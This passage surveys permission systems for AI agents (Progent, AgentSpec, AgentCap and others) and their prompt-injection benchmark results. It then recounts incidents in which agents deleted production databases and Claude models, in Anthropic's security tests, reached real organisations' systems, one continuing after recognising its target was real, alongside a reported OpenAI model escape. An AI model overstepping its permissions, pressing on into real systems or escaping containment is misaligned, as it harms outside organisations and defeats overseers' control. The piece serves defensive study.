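A fixed set of permissions is usually too broad, because an agent that handles many kinds of task needs many tools, but each task needs only a few. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give each task its own policy. The policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments. For the cleanup, it could contain the single rule

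allow `delete_folder` when `path` = "/data/test"

A program checks every call against the list. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule doesn't run. By default, the agent then receives an error message and can try something else.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This is risky because the agent may read text in which an attacker has hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and the model that writes the policy may follow them. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

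A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks this condition over all possible arguments. Any change that fails this check needs approval. The set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. In the cleanup, adding `/data/live` to the rule would need approval. But if the first policy allowed every path under `/data`, the agent could delete the live data without a policy change, and monotonic confinement would still hold.

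Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which injected instructions are meant to make an agent do something harmful. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and the agent completed about as many of the user's tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and handwritten rules reduced the rate to zero.

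In these runs Progent approved every proposed expansion automatically, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore did not affect the result, and the 1.0 percent measures how well a language model writes policies. When the first policy was left unchanged, 2.5 percent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have few to approve.

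*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that injected text may lead the update mechanism to loosen them. The solver helps prevent this loosening only if somebody rejects the bad expansions, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve them by mistake. They also exclude attacks that use only allowed calls, such as tricking an agent into favouring one product over another. When Progent runs as a proxy outside the agent, it doesn't monitor calls to the agent's built-in tools.

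### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes the rule language that did poorly in the *RoboSafe* comparison. Each rule specifies a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, and the agent must ask the user if the recipient is not a verified family member.

A rule can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action or ask a language model to reconsider. These responses offer different guarantees. Stopping the agent works regardless of what the model would have done next. Asking the user depends on the user's attention, and asking the model to reconsider returns the decision to the component that proposed the action.

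Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on a benchmark of risky programming requests, with 25 categories of 30 requests each. Their results add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79 percent. In two categories the rules flagged nothing because none of the programs contained the fault being tested. Without those categories the share is 91 percent, in line with the paper's claim of over 90 percent. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let those run.

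The agent ran no code for any of the 30 requests to delete sensitive files, so the experiment provides no evidence about the deletion rule.

On household tasks, AgentSpec's rules cut the rate of hazardous outcomes to zero in all ten categories, from as high as 79 percent, while completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Wang and colleagues had written these rules from descriptions of the risks they were about to test. AgentSpec did much worse on the same benchmark in *RoboSafe*, probably because it ran with different rules.

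OpenAI's o1 also wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the programming cases, and those rules caught 87.3 percent of the risky code in the remaining cases. For driving, o1 saw no examples, and its rules prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios.

### Newer permission systems

Several systems from 2026 also check where a request came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lets a policy allow or block an action based on which message led to it and who approved it. *AgentCap* (2026) issues a token for each permitted call and checks the source of the call's arguments, so it can allow a payment the user asked for but reject a recipient whose details came from a document the agent read.

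Other papers try to reduce errors in the policies or the monitor. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, because an agent can complete its task while breaking a policy unnoticed. *Agenra* (2026) uses a core written in Lean, a language in which programs can include mathematical proofs.

*Agenra* lists what such proofs leave out, including missing rules and corrupted records. If someone has tampered with a trusted address book, the monitor follows its rule correctly and approves the wrong address. This is the same problem as the live disk mounted at `/data/test`, which a verified monitor would also approve. The proofs also leave out partial failures. If a permitted call fails partway through, nothing undoes its effects.

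### A deleted course platform

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code, a coding agent, deleted the servers and database behind his online course platform in February 2026. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and its `destroy` command deletes everything on that list.

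Grigorev wanted to remove some duplicates that the agent had just created by mistake. When the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, he allowed it because he believed the state file listed only the duplicates. But the agent had replaced that file with an older one, from an archive Grigorev had copied from another computer, and the older file listed the live platform. The command was valid, he had permitted it, and it worked as designed, but he was wrong about what the state file listed.

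Grigorev had already noticed a problem that evening, when Terraform's dry run listed far more new resources than he expected. But in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview about the incident, he says he had switched off the agent's permission prompts, so it was already carrying out the plan while he was reading it.

The deletion also removed the automated backups he was relying on. Amazon, which hosted the database, still had a copy that he couldn't see, and restored it after 24 hours. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs Terraform commands himself. He has also added deletion protection, separate backups and a nightly test that restores one of them.

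In the interview, he argues that restricting an agent's access is stronger protection than filtering particular commands, because a capable agent can often find another way to do the same thing. However, he keeps development and production in one cloud account because he works alone and considers full separation too much overhead.

### A token for the whole account

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, from the cloud provider Railway, describes a similar deletion. In April 2026, a customer's coding agent sent a valid, authenticated request to delete a storage volume that held a live database. According to SC Media, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing.

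The failed assumption was that the agent's permissions matched its task. Its access token covered the customer's entire account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab admits that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. With a token limited to staging, the request would have failed regardless of why the agent sent it.

Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion, but its programming interface deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface. SC Media reports that the deletion also erased the volume's backups, but Abdelwahab says they only appeared to be unavailable and that Railway recovered all the customer's data.

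Abdelwahab also claims that agents cannot go rogue when they use Railway's newer interface for agents, because it offers only a predefined set of tools. This overstates the protection, because if one of the tools deletes databases, the model still chooses which database to delete.

### A test environment with internet access

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In these tests, a model had to find secret information on another machine in a simulated network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

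The sandbox's guarantee assumed that no such connection existed, but one had existed from the start. This mattered more than usual because Anthropic ran the models without the classifiers and monitoring it applies to its public products, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents across six runs. In the most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model's code ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

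The prompt's sentence about internet access did not contain the models and gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, while an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison of the models.

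Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure of the models, although it also says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour regardless of what the model believed. This is the company's own assessment, and it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

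Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic attributes that escape to a previously unknown software vulnerability. A check for open connections could have exposed the mistake in Anthropic's tests, but it would probably not have found an unknown vulnerability.
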